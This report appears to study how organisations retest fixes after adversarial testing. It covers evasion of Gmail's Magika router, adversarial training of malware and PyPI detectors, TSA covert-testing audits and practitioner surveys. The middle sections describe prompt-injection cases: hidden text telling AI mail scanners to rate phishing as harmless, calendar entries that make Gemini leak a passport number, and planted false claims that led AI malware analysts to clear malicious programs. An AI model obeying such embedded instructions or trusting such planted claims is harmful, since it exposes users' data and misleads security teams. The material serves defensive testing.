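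Magika's developers had said publicly that they hadn't designed it to withstand deliberate attacks. Gmail added it anyway because it was more accurate on many important file types, and came to rely on it for those types. An owner who puts a general-purpose component into a security system should test it as a security tool, even if it has worked well elsewhere.

Google had also published Magika, including its parameters, and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could have found the weakness by running a white-box attack on a private copy. As insiders, the researchers also had permission to test it on the live service and access to engineers who could deploy a fix.

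### Five bytes, thirteen bytes and one delivered file

The researchers first attacked Magika on its own, using 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes was enough to make it misidentify 90% of them. The researchers did not consider whether the altered files still worked, and many might not have opened.

In a second test, the researchers used seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and Excel, and changed only bytes they could alter without breaking the file. They now needed to change 13 bytes to mislead Magika in 90% of cases, and with no limit on changes they succeeded every time. The 13-byte result is more realistic, but it covers seven formats rather than 113, and it measures errors by the router, not malware delivered by Gmail.

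The number of bytes changed is also an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so an attacker can usually change 1,000 of them if necessary. The researchers used the count mainly to compare defences.

Tests of fraud models must also check whether an altered input is still a usable attack. A card thief can choose the amount and timing of a payment, for example, but can't change the victim's past spending. *FraudBench* (2026) argues that discarding impossible attacks after a test isn't equivalent to generating only possible ones. A search limited to possible attacks from the start may find some that an unrestricted search misses. Much of the published work on fraud models is confined to the laboratory. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents an attack on card-fraud detectors, calls for more realistic tests before anyone uses the attack to check the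 systems that banks run.

The Gmail researchers sent a malicious PDF through the live service, using only accounts they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. They tested only one file this way, so there is no success rate for the full attack. They also had to send the PDF without its filename extension, because Gmail uses extensions to route files. The file still opened normally on one version of Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension first.

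The choice of file also makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers picked a PDF that popular antivirus products didn't detect, so that Gmail's first scan wouldn't stop it. They state that the correct scanner would have caught the file, but a PDF that evades most antivirus products might have had a fair chance of evading Gmail's PDF scanner too.

### Six attempts at a fix

The obvious first step was to stop using the public model in Gmail. If Google kept the new parameters secret, attackers would have to develop their files on stand-in models they had trained themselves.

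Retraining Magika with a new random seed, which gives the same design different parameters, cut the attackers' success rate at ten bytes from 90% to 35%. But attackers can get around this defense by training several stand-in models and looking for a file that fools all of them at once. Even one extra model helped noticeably, and with enough models the attackers did almost as well as if they had attacked the target directly. A team that stopped testing after the first result could have wrongly reported that retraining blocked most attacks.

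Three other changes failed in much the same way:

- Changing the internal design of the private model made attackers alter more bytes, until they trained stand-ins with a variety of designs.
- Changing which parts of the file the model reads worked better, but a large collection of stand-ins still pushed the success rate above 90%. Attackers could save effort by sending test files and working out from the results which parts the model was reading.
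- Training the public model so that its weaknesses differed from the private model's cost little accuracy, but attackers overcame this too by training more models.

Adversarial training means adding correctly labelled attack examples to the training data. The researchers trained models on attacks of up to 5, 10 and 15 bytes. Each model became more resistant to attacks within its limit, but attacks that went beyond the limit soon succeeded nearly every time. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with 10-byte attacks and to below 90% with 15-byte attacks. Even the fall to 97% triples the number of unaltered files that the router misidentifies, and some of those could be malware that goes to the wrong scanner without any effort by an attacker.

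The fix Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally has at least ten. Without the key, attackers can't predict what the model will receive when they change a byte, so substitute models trained with other keys are little help in planning an attack. More rounds would scramble the bytes more thoroughly, but they would also hide the patterns the model uses to recognise files, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tried them. One round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

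Against this version, an attacker with 512 stand-in models had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time.

The attackers had the model's parameters in the 13-byte test but neither the parameters nor the key in the 50-byte test, so comparing the two results doesn't show that the model is now much harder to fool. The researchers accept that an attacker with both could still succeed. So could an attacker who sent enough files to the live service and learned from the responses, and changing a large number of bytes at random can also confuse the model. The researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, and they seem to have achieved that against attackers working from the public copy.

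The fix also makes outside testing less informative, because the public copy of Magika is no longer the model Gmail uses. Outside testers may report weaknesses that Gmail's model doesn't have or miss ones that it does. Google therefore depends more on its own testers than before.

The Gmail team approved publication of these results once the fix was in place. A team whose fix had failed would have less reason to agree, so published cases probably make internal testing look more successful than it usually is.

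### Retraining on home-made attacks

Adversarial training worked badly for Magika, but vendors of malware detectors have reported better results. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes an automated system that alters known malware and adds the new versions to the training data. The system can produce millions of different samples. Because these are working programs, the company can also run them against its full product.

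CrowdStrike's headline result was a 19% increase in "retention of malware samples at high confidence levels". This appears to count malware that the model still rates as clearly malicious after someone has altered it. It isn't a detection rate. A file whose score drops from very high to moderately high may still be over the blocking threshold, so some of the gain may involve files the product would have blocked anyway. CrowdStrike gave no starting figure, so retention could have risen from 50% to about 60%, or from 80% to about 95%.

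In a separate experiment that is easier to interpret, adding more attack samples raised the model's malware detection rate from 80% to 90% at the same false alarm rate, on data chosen to resemble real files.

Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* reports a similar exercise at Palo Alto Networks, another security company. Its researchers used a language model to rewrite malicious web scripts and discarded any rewrite that changed what the script did. They got 88% of a few hundred scripts past the company's own detector. They then retrained the detector on 10,000 rewritten versions of scripts from 2021 and earlier. The retrained detector then detected 10% more real malicious scripts from 2022 and later.

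Splitting the data by date was a good choice because it tests the detector on attacks that didn't exist when its training data ended. But Unit 42 gave no false alarm rate. It also didn't report what happened when it attacked the retrained detector, so the 88% could have fallen a lot or only slightly.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, measured the gains and costs of adversarial training. The team, which included researchers from the software company SAP, built a detector for malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Before adversarial training, the detector found 95% of ordinary malicious packages in a research collection but only 24% of those the team had disguised. After retraining, it found 87% of new disguised packages that the team had made specifically to fool the retrained model. All these results allow false alarms on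 1% of harmless packages.

The researchers then ran the detector on everything uploaded to PyPI over 80 days, which included 354 malicious packages that they knew of. They varied how many of their generated attack samples they added to the training data:

| Share of attack samples added | Malicious packages found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 242 | 1,210 |
| 10% | 223 | 1,219 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,210 |
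| 50% | 237 | 1,218 |
| 100% | 146 | 1,219 |

With all the samples added, the detector made 96 fewer real detections. Of the ten amounts the team tried, only adding 20% of the samples did better than adding none. The detector retrained that way found six more of the disguised packages and two fewer of the others, a net gain of four. The team chose 20% because it did best on these same uploads, so even that gain may be partly luck.

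A later trial gives a fairer comparison because the team had already settled on 20%. Over 37 days, the detector found 147 of 216 malicious packages when trained without artificial attack samples and 153 when trained with them. Retraining it on the real packages from the first trial instead raised the count to 167, and using both kinds of data raised it to 180. An owner with a limited budget for retraining should therefore probably collect recent real attacks before generating artificial ones.

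The value of adversarial training also depends on the attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies detectors that adapt to new malware every month. Against attacks that altered the program file itself, adversarial training helped only marginally and severely reduced normal detection. The detector already resisted those attacks surprisingly well. Owners should therefore measure how well an attack works before adding a defence against it.

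In *REPLICANT* (2026), adversarial training on more varied attacks gave detectors better protection against an attacker they hadn't been trained on. It also slightly improved most detectors' results as malware changed over time. However, adversarial training lowered the detectors' initial performance.

### Moving the threshold

Changing a threshold is quicker than retraining, and the owner can reverse it within minutes. Montaruli and colleagues show what it costs. These are the results for their final detector over the same 37 days:

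| False alarm limit | Found, out of 216 | False alarms per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92 | 2 |
| 1% | 180 | 21 |
| 10% | 196 | 247 |
| 30% | 208 | 743 |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to check alerts, and each alert takes roughly a minute. Checking alerts at the 1% limit would take about two and a half hours a week, so they could realistically use only the strictest setting, which misses more than half the malicious packages. They have already abandoned one scanner, introduced in 2020, because it raised too many false alarms.

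A company that uses only a small part of PyPI can use a looser limit. The team also ran the detector on 1,596 package releases used in a large software company's products. At the 10% setting, it raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or just over one a day. None of the releases was malicious, so the trial measured how much work the setting creates, but not how many attacks it would catch.

An attack that scores as well as genuine input, like the invented bank's injected videos, needs a fix other than changing the threshold. In Unit 42's worked example, rewriting a phishing script lowered its score from almost 1 to less than 0.01. A threshold low enough to catch it would probably block much of the web.

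### Extra layers and stricter instructions

An owner can also add a defence around the model instead of changing the model itself. This is common with language-model assistants, which have to read text written by attackers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that security logs routinely record what an attacker sends, so an assistant that reads the logs also reads the attacker's words. Attackers have begun to exploit this. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake invoice from September 2025 with hidden text telling language models to classify it as harmless.

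*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a later phishing campaign that also carried hidden text for AI scanners. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime, which sells mail filters, and report that its product caught the messages. They don't say how many similar messages it missed, which a vendor often can't know.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google responds to such attacks on its assistant for mail and documents. Google learns of the attacks from human testers, automated testing, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new, classify it and assign someone to handle it. They then generate variants for training and testing.

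Google can respond to an urgent threat by changing a rule, which is faster than retraining a model. A rule can, for example, block a particular pattern of text or require the user's confirmation before the assistant acts. But a rule written for one attack may well miss a rewording of it, so retraining still has to follow. Gavish reports that hardening the model reduced the success rate of attacks, but doesn't give the rates before or after.

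*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, covers tests of eight extra defences for a version of the company's Gemini model. Attackers hid instructions in a calendar entry to make the assistant reveal the user's passport number. One defence was a filter that looked for unnatural text. Even when the researchers let it wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, because some attacks used natural sentences.

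Ending the assistant's instructions with a warning not to reveal private information worked much better, but it could also stop the assistant from doing useful work, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent at the user's request.

Stricter instructions had a similar partial effect on AI malware analysts. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) planted false information in malicious programs to make them look like legitimate security software. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict to harmless on 30 of the 35 programs it had previously recognised as malicious. Telling the model to verify what it read roughly halved the wrong verdicts, but 42.9% of the malicious programs still passed as harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 often kept their verdicts but became less confident or rated the threat as less severe, which could still lower an alert's priority in an analyst's queue.

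Choi and colleagues recommend a redesign that separates facts the system has verified from claims an attacker could have written. An attacker can label a program as coming from a well-known company, but a valid digital signature is harder to fake. The redesign should protect against more kinds of false claim than a stricter instruction can, but it takes more work and may bring more suspicion on legitimate software that has no signature.

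### Adding a person

Testers can also get past human reviewers. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on 12 months of attacks by the company's red team on AI agents in use. The team defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard.

Reviewers also can't correct mistakes in cases that don't reach them. In the alert-reading system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, possibly without human review. To reduce this risk, the system's instructions make it harder to close an alert than to pass it on. The assistant can close an alert only if there is evidence that the activity is harmless or the alert contains no sign of an attack, and failing to find related threats elsewhere isn't enough.

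As a second safeguard, an operator could have analysts review a random sample of closed alerts. If none of 300 turns out to be a real attack, the rate of wrongly closed alerts is probably below 1%. A company that closes 10,000 alerts a month could still be closing nearly 100 of them by mistake, so the analysts should also look for alerts containing text that an attacker might have written for the assistant.

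### Designing the retest

Retesting a fix requires more than one set of attacks, because testers have to find out whether the fix works, whether attackers can get round it and what else it has changed.

| What to test | What a bad result would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| The original attack samples | The fix doesn't work, or hasn't reached the live product |
| Variants that the developers haven't had | The model has learned to recognise particular samples |
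| Stronger versions of the same attack | The fix works only up to the strength used in training |
| New attacks by testers who know about the fix | An adaptive attacker can get round it |
| Other attacks with the same goal | Attackers can switch methods |
| Ordinary inputs | The fix harms honest users or normal detection |

The Gmail study shows why the list should include the stronger versions. If testers had retested the model trained on 10-byte attacks and also stopped at ten bytes, the results would have looked encouraging. Testers should report the success rate at several strengths, including some well beyond what the developers prepared for.

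Testers need new attacks because old ones can make a defence look better than it is. When Choi and colleagues put direct orders to the model inside 35 malicious programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fooled on none of them, but false background information fooled it on 30. An owner who retested only with direct orders could have wrongly declared the problem solved.

But testers also have to keep the old attacks in the test. The Google DeepMind researchers ran three methods of attack on each of the eight defences for Gemini. Attacks built against the defended model did at least as well as the older ones in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences interfere with the search for an attack without making the model safe. An automated attacker makes small changes and keeps those that bring it closer to success. If the defence makes the feedback erratic,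 the search fails, while an attack built earlier on the undefended model may still work. If the testers had run only the new attacks, they would have taken a failed search as evidence of a stronger defence.

Running the same attacks with the fix on and off helps separate its effect from that of other changes. According to Gavish, Google does this for its assistant, using attacks on whole products such as Gmail and Docs. It also keeps the generated attacks used for training separate from those used for testing. But both sets come from the same catalogue, so a good result mainly shows that the defence can handle variations on attacks Google already knows about.

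Testers should also use the real model. *Poisoning the Watchtower* introduces a simple simulated analyst so that others can repeat the work cheaply, and compares it with a live language model. The results differed enough that the paper advises against using simulations in place of the model. A simulation is still useful for checking that the test software works before paying for thousands of queries.

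Automated attackers can supply new samples for every retest, but they may become repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks an AI attacker that learned from its successes. By the twelfth round, its attacks succeeded more often than at the start, but their variety had fallen by 37% to 39%. Part of the fall came from changes in the length of the attacks. The study had only three runs and no comparison group, so the cause remains uncertain. An owner who counted only successful attacks would have thought the tester was improving and missed the loss of variety.

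Owners can counter this by bringing in attackers who think differently. In the challenge described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), members of the public attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted their messages to several defences. A company could run a smaller version by asking staff from another department to spend a day attacking the repaired tool. The company can then add the successful attacks to its regular test set and run that set automatically on every later version.

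## Audits of a long-running programme: US airport screening

The researchers who attacked Gmail worked closely with the engineers who could repair it, but in many organisations testers have to pass their findings to another department and wait. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and baggage at about 440 US airports, has an unusually long public record of what can happen to such findings. Its testers began trying to get fake bombs and other threats past TSA checkpoints in September 2002, and auditors have reviewed the programme several times since.

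Two bodies do most of the auditing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and examines how TSA runs its tests. The inspector general of DHS, TSA's parent department, also sends investigators to run their own covert tests.

These audits are not studies of AI. A checkpoint combines scanners with officers who check documents, read X-ray images and search people. For checked baggage, machines automatically measure the objects in a suitcase and raise an alarm if something resembles an explosive. A test item gets through only if every layer misses it, so an alert officer can hide the failure of a scanner. Even if TSA published its detection rates, they wouldn't give the error rate of any piece of software. (TSA also uses face recognition, which the inspector general audited separately. Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding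 Passenger Facial*, report a problem with how the agency protects the data.)

The lessons that apply to AI tools are mostly about what the organisation does with a finding. Lessons about training apply less well. By law, an officer who fails a covert test can't do that part of the job again until they have had more training, and fixing a general weakness means retraining officers all over the country. A malware detector's vendor can change every copy with one update, though a mistake in the update also reaches every copy.

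### Failures without causes

By 2008, TSA's headquarters inspectors had several years of covert test results, but according to GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), they hadn't systematically recorded why tests failed. They also hadn't collected information on what officers did well when they caught an item.

The inspectors gave two reasons. A failure can have several causes, which makes it hard to identify one. And if a scanner doesn't react to a fake bomb, the fake may not be enough like a real bomb to set off the alarm.

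The second reason is fair, and testers of malware detectors face the same problem when an altered file no longer works. That problem justifies checking the test item, but it doesn't justify leaving the cause blank. An inspector could write "no alarm from scanner, test item not yet checked" and have a specialist examine the item afterwards.

GAO also found that TSA had no process to ensure that managers considered the inspectors' recommendations, or that anyone recorded why TSA had accepted or rejected them. Senior officials received regular briefings on the results, but without written reasons, a new manager can't tell whether TSA chose to accept a weakness or forgot about it.

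*Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), from the inspector general's office, describes a later audit of checked baggage screening in which both people and machines failed. TSA had no process for finding out why equipment had missed an item, and it couldn't independently check whether its explosives detection machines were working to the correct standard. It had spent $540 million on baggage screening equipment and $11 million on training since 2009, but the auditors saw no improvement over their 2009 results. Without knowing what caused the failures, TSA could hardly tell whether it was spending too much on machines and too little on people.

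Of the TSA findings, this one most resembles the situation of a bank that buys a liveness check. The bank can see that a fake got through, but it may depend on the vendor to explain why.

### Different testers, different results

GAO returned to the subject in *Aviation Security* (2019), the public version of a classified audit. By then, two TSA offices were running covert tests. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, while Security Operations used two kinds of team to test only whether officers followed procedures.

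| Testers | What they tested | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Officers, procedures and machines | 280 tests for one scenario in fiscal year 2016 |
| Security Operations' airport teams | Officers' performance | About 80 teams |
| Security Operations' travelling teams | The same scenarios, as a check on the airport teams | About 30 people in six teams |

GAO thought well of Inspection's methods, which the office had redesigned in 2016. Statisticians and engineers helped plan the tests and chose airports at random, so that the results would apply beyond the airports tested. Specialists at headquarters built every test item and hid it the same way each time. The testers had cover stories about their travel and told the airport's head of security about each test only just before they began. They tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word spreads quickly once officers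 at one checkpoint know. The team decided before testing began which results it would exclude, so nobody could drop an inconvenient result later.

To check the airport teams' results, the travelling teams ran the same scenarios, and TSA expected the two detection rates to differ by no more than a set number of percentage points. GAO calculated the rates itself, using 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018.

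Tests of checked baggage stayed within the limit in all three half-year periods. Checkpoint tests exceeded it every time, both for items hidden on the tester's body and for items in carry-on bags, and the airport teams always reported the higher detection rate. If the two kinds of team had been equivalent, the chance of the airport teams reporting the higher rate in all six comparisons would have been about 1 in 64, even before considering the size of the gaps.

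GAO found some possible reasons during its visits. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them, which could have warned officers, and staff said this was routine. At another, an officer said that colleagues often recognised a test because the airport used the same bag every time. Airport teams also had to buy some of the materials for their test items themselves, so an item could be easier to spot at one airport than at another.

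GAO watched only three airport-team tests, all at one airport, and officers caught the item in each. Three catches in a row would happen one time in eight even if officers normally caught only half the items. The airports also may not be responsible for the whole gap, since the travelling teams had more training and may have been better at smuggling items past officers.

But an earlier study had similar results. In 2015, a contractor repeated the tests that airport staff had been running, and officers did worse than they had in the staff's tests. TSA concluded that its airports had probably overstated their performance, partly because they hadn't kept the tests secret.

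GAO does not publicly explain why the baggage tests agreed. One possible reason is that a suitcase on a conveyor belt gives officers fewer clues that they are being tested than a familiar tester or a hovering supervisor does. Such clues don't affect the machine that raises the first alarm. For the same reason, a bank can test its liveness check openly and save covert attacks for the fraud team and the helpdesk.

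Every quarter, TSA reported the airport teams' inflated detection rates to the White House budget office as an official measure of performance. From fiscal year 2018, it also judged the heads of security at airports partly on how closely the two sets of results agreed. This gave them a reason to run honest tests, but they were still responsible for both the officers and the teams testing them.

### Choosing causes and choosing attacks

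By the 2019 audit, Security Operations was recording a cause for each failure. The form offered three main categories: the officer didn't know what to do, did it incorrectly, or didn't think it important enough. All three concern the officer, because these tests weren't meant to measure equipment.

In most of the failures GAO watched, the travelling testers chose the same cause, and they said they did so by default after ruling out the other two. Government researchers who evaluated the form in 2017 had already found that testers were unclear about what the categories meant. So TSA had filled the gap GAO found in 2008 with data that looked complete but wasn't reliable. A bank could easily make the same mistake with a drop-down menu for why a deepfake got through. Including "unknown" as an option and asking for the evidence behind every other answer would help.

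Security Operations also chose its attacks without using TSA's own threat assessment. In 2016, that assessment listed 20 kinds of attack through the lanes for pre-approved travellers, who get lighter screening. Of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned for fiscal year 2017, only one tested those lanes. Officials said they relied mainly on professional judgment about which procedures officers tended to neglect. That's a reasonable way to find training needs, but TSA learns little from it about the attacks it has most reason to expect.

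Some findings led to changes. In early 2016, an analysis of test results showed that officers had trouble judging certain objects in X-ray images. TSA tried having passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags, which gives a clearer image. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA had introduced the procedure nationwide by September 2018.

### Nine weaknesses and no deadlines

Inspection had no power to make other offices fix what it found. In 2015, TSA therefore created a central repair process, in which senior officials review each weakness and name an office to lead the work on it. Inspection sent nine weaknesses to this process, only three of them directly about checkpoints or checked baggage. In September 2018, they stood as follows:

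| Status | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- |
| Closed after two years, because an office had changed its policy | 1 |
| Office named and repairs under way | 3 |
| Office named but no repairs under way | 2 |
| Without a responsible office for 4, 5 and 7 months, until TSA named one that September | 3 |

GAO concluded that the process had not formally resolved any of the nine weaknesses. The five in the second and third rows had been under review for 9 to 30 months. TSA hadn't consistently recorded the dates for two of them, so GAO couldn't work out how long TSA had taken to name an office.

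The main organisational cause was that the TSA office in charge of enforcing deadlines hadn't set any, and nobody was responsible for reporting stalled work. EU rules for financial firms, by contrast, require the remediation plan to name a responsible person and an expected completion date for each finding.

TSA gave other reasons, including technical repairs that needed several offices to cooperate. Two of the weaknesses had each remained unresolved for more than two years, one partly because of changes in the agency's leadership and the other because of staff changes in the office responsible. Even with those changes, a deadline would have shown a new manager what was overdue.

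TSA sometimes took temporary measures against a weakness while it worked on a permanent fix. For example, when testers found that explosives specialists were using equipment incorrectly to clear passengers, headquarters sent airports interim guidance.

The programme was weaker on retests. According to GAO, Inspection might in some cases test a repair after TSA had closed the weakness, so a failed retest would mean reopening it.

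### What TSA closed later

In June 2019, GAO told Congress that TSA still hadn't closed any of the nine weaknesses through the process. TSA was changing the process itself, however, and GAO eventually marked all nine of its own recommendations as implemented. (It's a coincidence that there were also nine of these.)

Under the new rules, TSA's leaders have 60 days to name a responsible office and set out a plan. Each weakness has a senior sponsor, and TSA reviews progress quarterly. If an office misses a milestone, the case goes to a group that includes the head of the agency. TSA also rewrote its definitions of the causes of failure and replaced the old categories with a list tied to the procedure under test.

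GAO's public updates on the recommendations don't report whether TSA repaired the nine weaknesses. GAO closed its recommendations about deadlines after TSA revised the written rules, which is evidence that a better procedure existed in 2019 but not that staff followed it. A bill in the Congressional Record (2019) would have provided that evidence by requiring TSA to send Congress a yearly document with the deadline for each weakness, or a finding that full repair was impossible, and the results of any retest.

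In response to the concerns about data quality, TSA reviewed its tests and found that neither the airport teams' results nor the travelling teams' results were reliable enough for national analysis. This cast doubt on the benchmark GAO had used to question the airports' results, but it didn't make those results any more reliable. In March 2020, TSA began Index Testing, a new programme with specially trained teams and standardised test items.

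This was at least the third redesign of the airport tests:

| Programme | Problem, or what is known |
| --- | --- |
| Local tests before the redesign reported in 2008 | Structure and frequency varied between airports |
| Aviation Screening Assessment Program, until 2016 | Officers did worse when a contractor ran the same tests |
| Airport and travelling teams, from 2016 | Neither set of results was reliable nationally |
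| Index Testing, from March 2020 | GAO accepted it after the first quarter's results |

Each redesign addressed real faults but meant that results from before and after it could no longer be compared directly. An owner that changes its test method should run the old and new methods side by side for at least one round, to tell whether a change in results comes from the tool or the test.

### A finding restricted to 13 people

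The 60-day rule can work only if a finding reaches the people who have to act on it. In July 2025, Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. TSA had introduced the requirement to remove them after a man tried to blow up an airliner in 2001 with explosives hidden in his shoes. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that covert testers had raised concerns after the change that the scanners couldn't reliably detect threats in footwear.

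The testers came from the inspector general's office, which is outside TSA but within the same department. CBS News refers at one point to "TSA's red team testing", but the same article attributes the audit to the inspector general's office. So does a letter included in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, published by Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

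| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 July 2025 | The new shoe policy starts |
| 26 August | The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, sends Noem an urgent warning |
| 18 September | DHS restricts who may see a key finding |
| 1 November | Cuffari's office issues its final report |
| 30 January 2026 | The 90-day limit for a formal response expires |
| 4 March | Cuffari writes to TSA that his office has received no response, written or oral |
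| 3 April | Duckworth demands an end to the policy |

The restriction limited the finding to 13 people. Seven worked at DHS, three were members of Congress, two worked for the inspector general and one worked in the president's executive office. TSA's leaders were not among them, and sharing the finding further required Noem's written permission. Cuffari asked her to lift the restriction so that his office could discuss the problem with TSA. When CBS News published its article, nearly five months after the final report, he still had no formal response, and the recommendations were officially "open and unresolved".

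It isn't clear how much TSA's leaders knew. According to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, the agency's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with it. Both accounts could be true if she read a version without the restricted finding. If she did see that finding, secrecy alone doesn't explain why TSA failed to respond.

The missing response also doesn't prove that nobody acted. Noem had told Congress under oath that DHS had implemented all the recommendations, but Cuffari said he had received no evidence of this. DHS disputes the inspector general's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Duckworth is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration. The public can't read the report to judge who is right about the danger.

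The policy was still in force in April, when CBS News published *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. Price (2026) reports in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, defended it at a House hearing in November and said it had never put travellers at risk.

If the inspector general is right about the scanners, the old rule compensated for a weakness in them, and removing the rule exposed that weakness. The same could happen to a bank that stops having staff review video calls because its liveness check seems to work well. The bank should run test attacks on the liveness check without staff review before it ends the reviews for customers.

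Outside auditors also depend on the organisation's cooperation. Cuffari wrote that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office, in a letter that Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached to his own. Cuffari listed 11 refusals of access. In one, TSA gave the auditors extracts from a passenger-screening database but no direct access, so they couldn't validate the extracts. The letter doesn't mention the checkpoint tests, but anyone auditing an AI tool from logs selected by its vendor would face the same difficulty.

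### Secrecy and the missing rates

TSA has good reasons for secrecy. Attackers could use a published list of items and detection rates to choose what to carry, and officers behave differently when they know about a test. An internal message to TSA staff once described a pair of covert testers. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests were compromised, according to Defense Daily.

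The restriction on the shoe finding was different because it kept the details from the agency that had to fix the problem. When an owner restricts access to a finding, the first person given access should be someone with the authority to fix the weakness. The owner should also record who can give others access if that person needs help.

The public audits support these conclusions about causes, responsibility and deadlines because GAO could read TSA's files and compare dates. They provide no comparable evidence about how well the checkpoints work. GAO had to leave out the detection rates, the difference TSA allowed between the rates reported by its two kinds of team, and the actual differences. Readers can learn that the airport teams reported higher rates, but not whether the difference was 5 percentage points or 50. The public also cannot tell whether officers catch more threats now than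 in 2008.

An organisation's own testers may already have found a problem that outside tests reveal. After auditors found very high failure rates at checkpoints, John Roth, then the DHS inspector general, told a House subcommittee that TSA wasn't surprised, because its internal tests had produced similar results. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports the remark but doesn't give the failure rates.

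A system owner that has to keep its success rates secret can still publish how many findings are open, how long each has been open, and how many repairs have passed a retest. GAO published the first two figures for TSA's nine weaknesses without revealing how to exploit any of them.

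## Surveys and interviews on what organisations do

Unlike GAO, which could read TSA's files, researchers can't read the files of companies that run malware detectors and face logins, so they have to ask the people who work there. Surveys tend to mix three separate questions: whether people worry about attacks on their AI systems, whether they have seen any, and whether they attack the systems themselves to find weaknesses. A bank may worry about deepfakes but never test its liveness check, and it may report no attacks because nobody looks for them.

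### Who took part

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, who worked for Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were in cybersecurity. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to a developer who built models and to someone responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

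*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at small European companies, mostly start-ups, who were asked to draw their systems and the threats to them. The researchers had also approached two large multinationals, but both refused after assessing the risks of taking part. Several of the same researchers then surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), recruiting many of them by direct message in online communities. About a quarter were academics without industry experience.

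Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, used the freelancing site Upwork to hire 21 data scientists and engineers for interviews. They didn't mention security in the advertisement, so that people interested in it wouldn't be more likely to apply. Most worked on things like sales forecasts, property values and transcription.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through an alumni message board and posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so some of the answers may be about three years older than the paper.

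| Study | Worry | Attacks seen | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Yes | No | Only whether organisations secure their systems |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Yes | Some accounts | No |
| Grosse and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Asked, but the paper gives no figure |
| Mink and colleagues | Yes | In passing | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues | No | No | How testers work, not how common testing is |
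| Kakkad and colleagues | Yes | Weaknesses, not attacks | No |

None of these researchers drew a random sample or set out to study access controls. They asked about AI systems in general, most of which don't control access.

### Worry about attacks

All 28 organisations in the 2020 study said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, whose main problems were targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". In the 2022 survey, 17% of respondents rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as high or very high, and about half rated it as low or very low.

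Some of this lack of concern may be justified. The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing evasion was that an attacker couldn't reach the data going into the model. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) similarly suggests that concern is modest because companies give outsiders little access to their models. That reasoning is fair for a company that forecasts its own sales, but a mail filter or a face login has to accept input from strangers. Respondents from IT security companies rated evasion as more relevant than other respondents did.

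In other cases people weren't worried because they had misunderstood the attack. One person Mink and colleagues interviewed worked for a company whose customers queried its models over the internet. He thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to fool a model, when an attacker could do it by sending queries like any customer.

Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. They found no such link for people with a background in machine learning, but with only 12 respondents they could easily have missed one.

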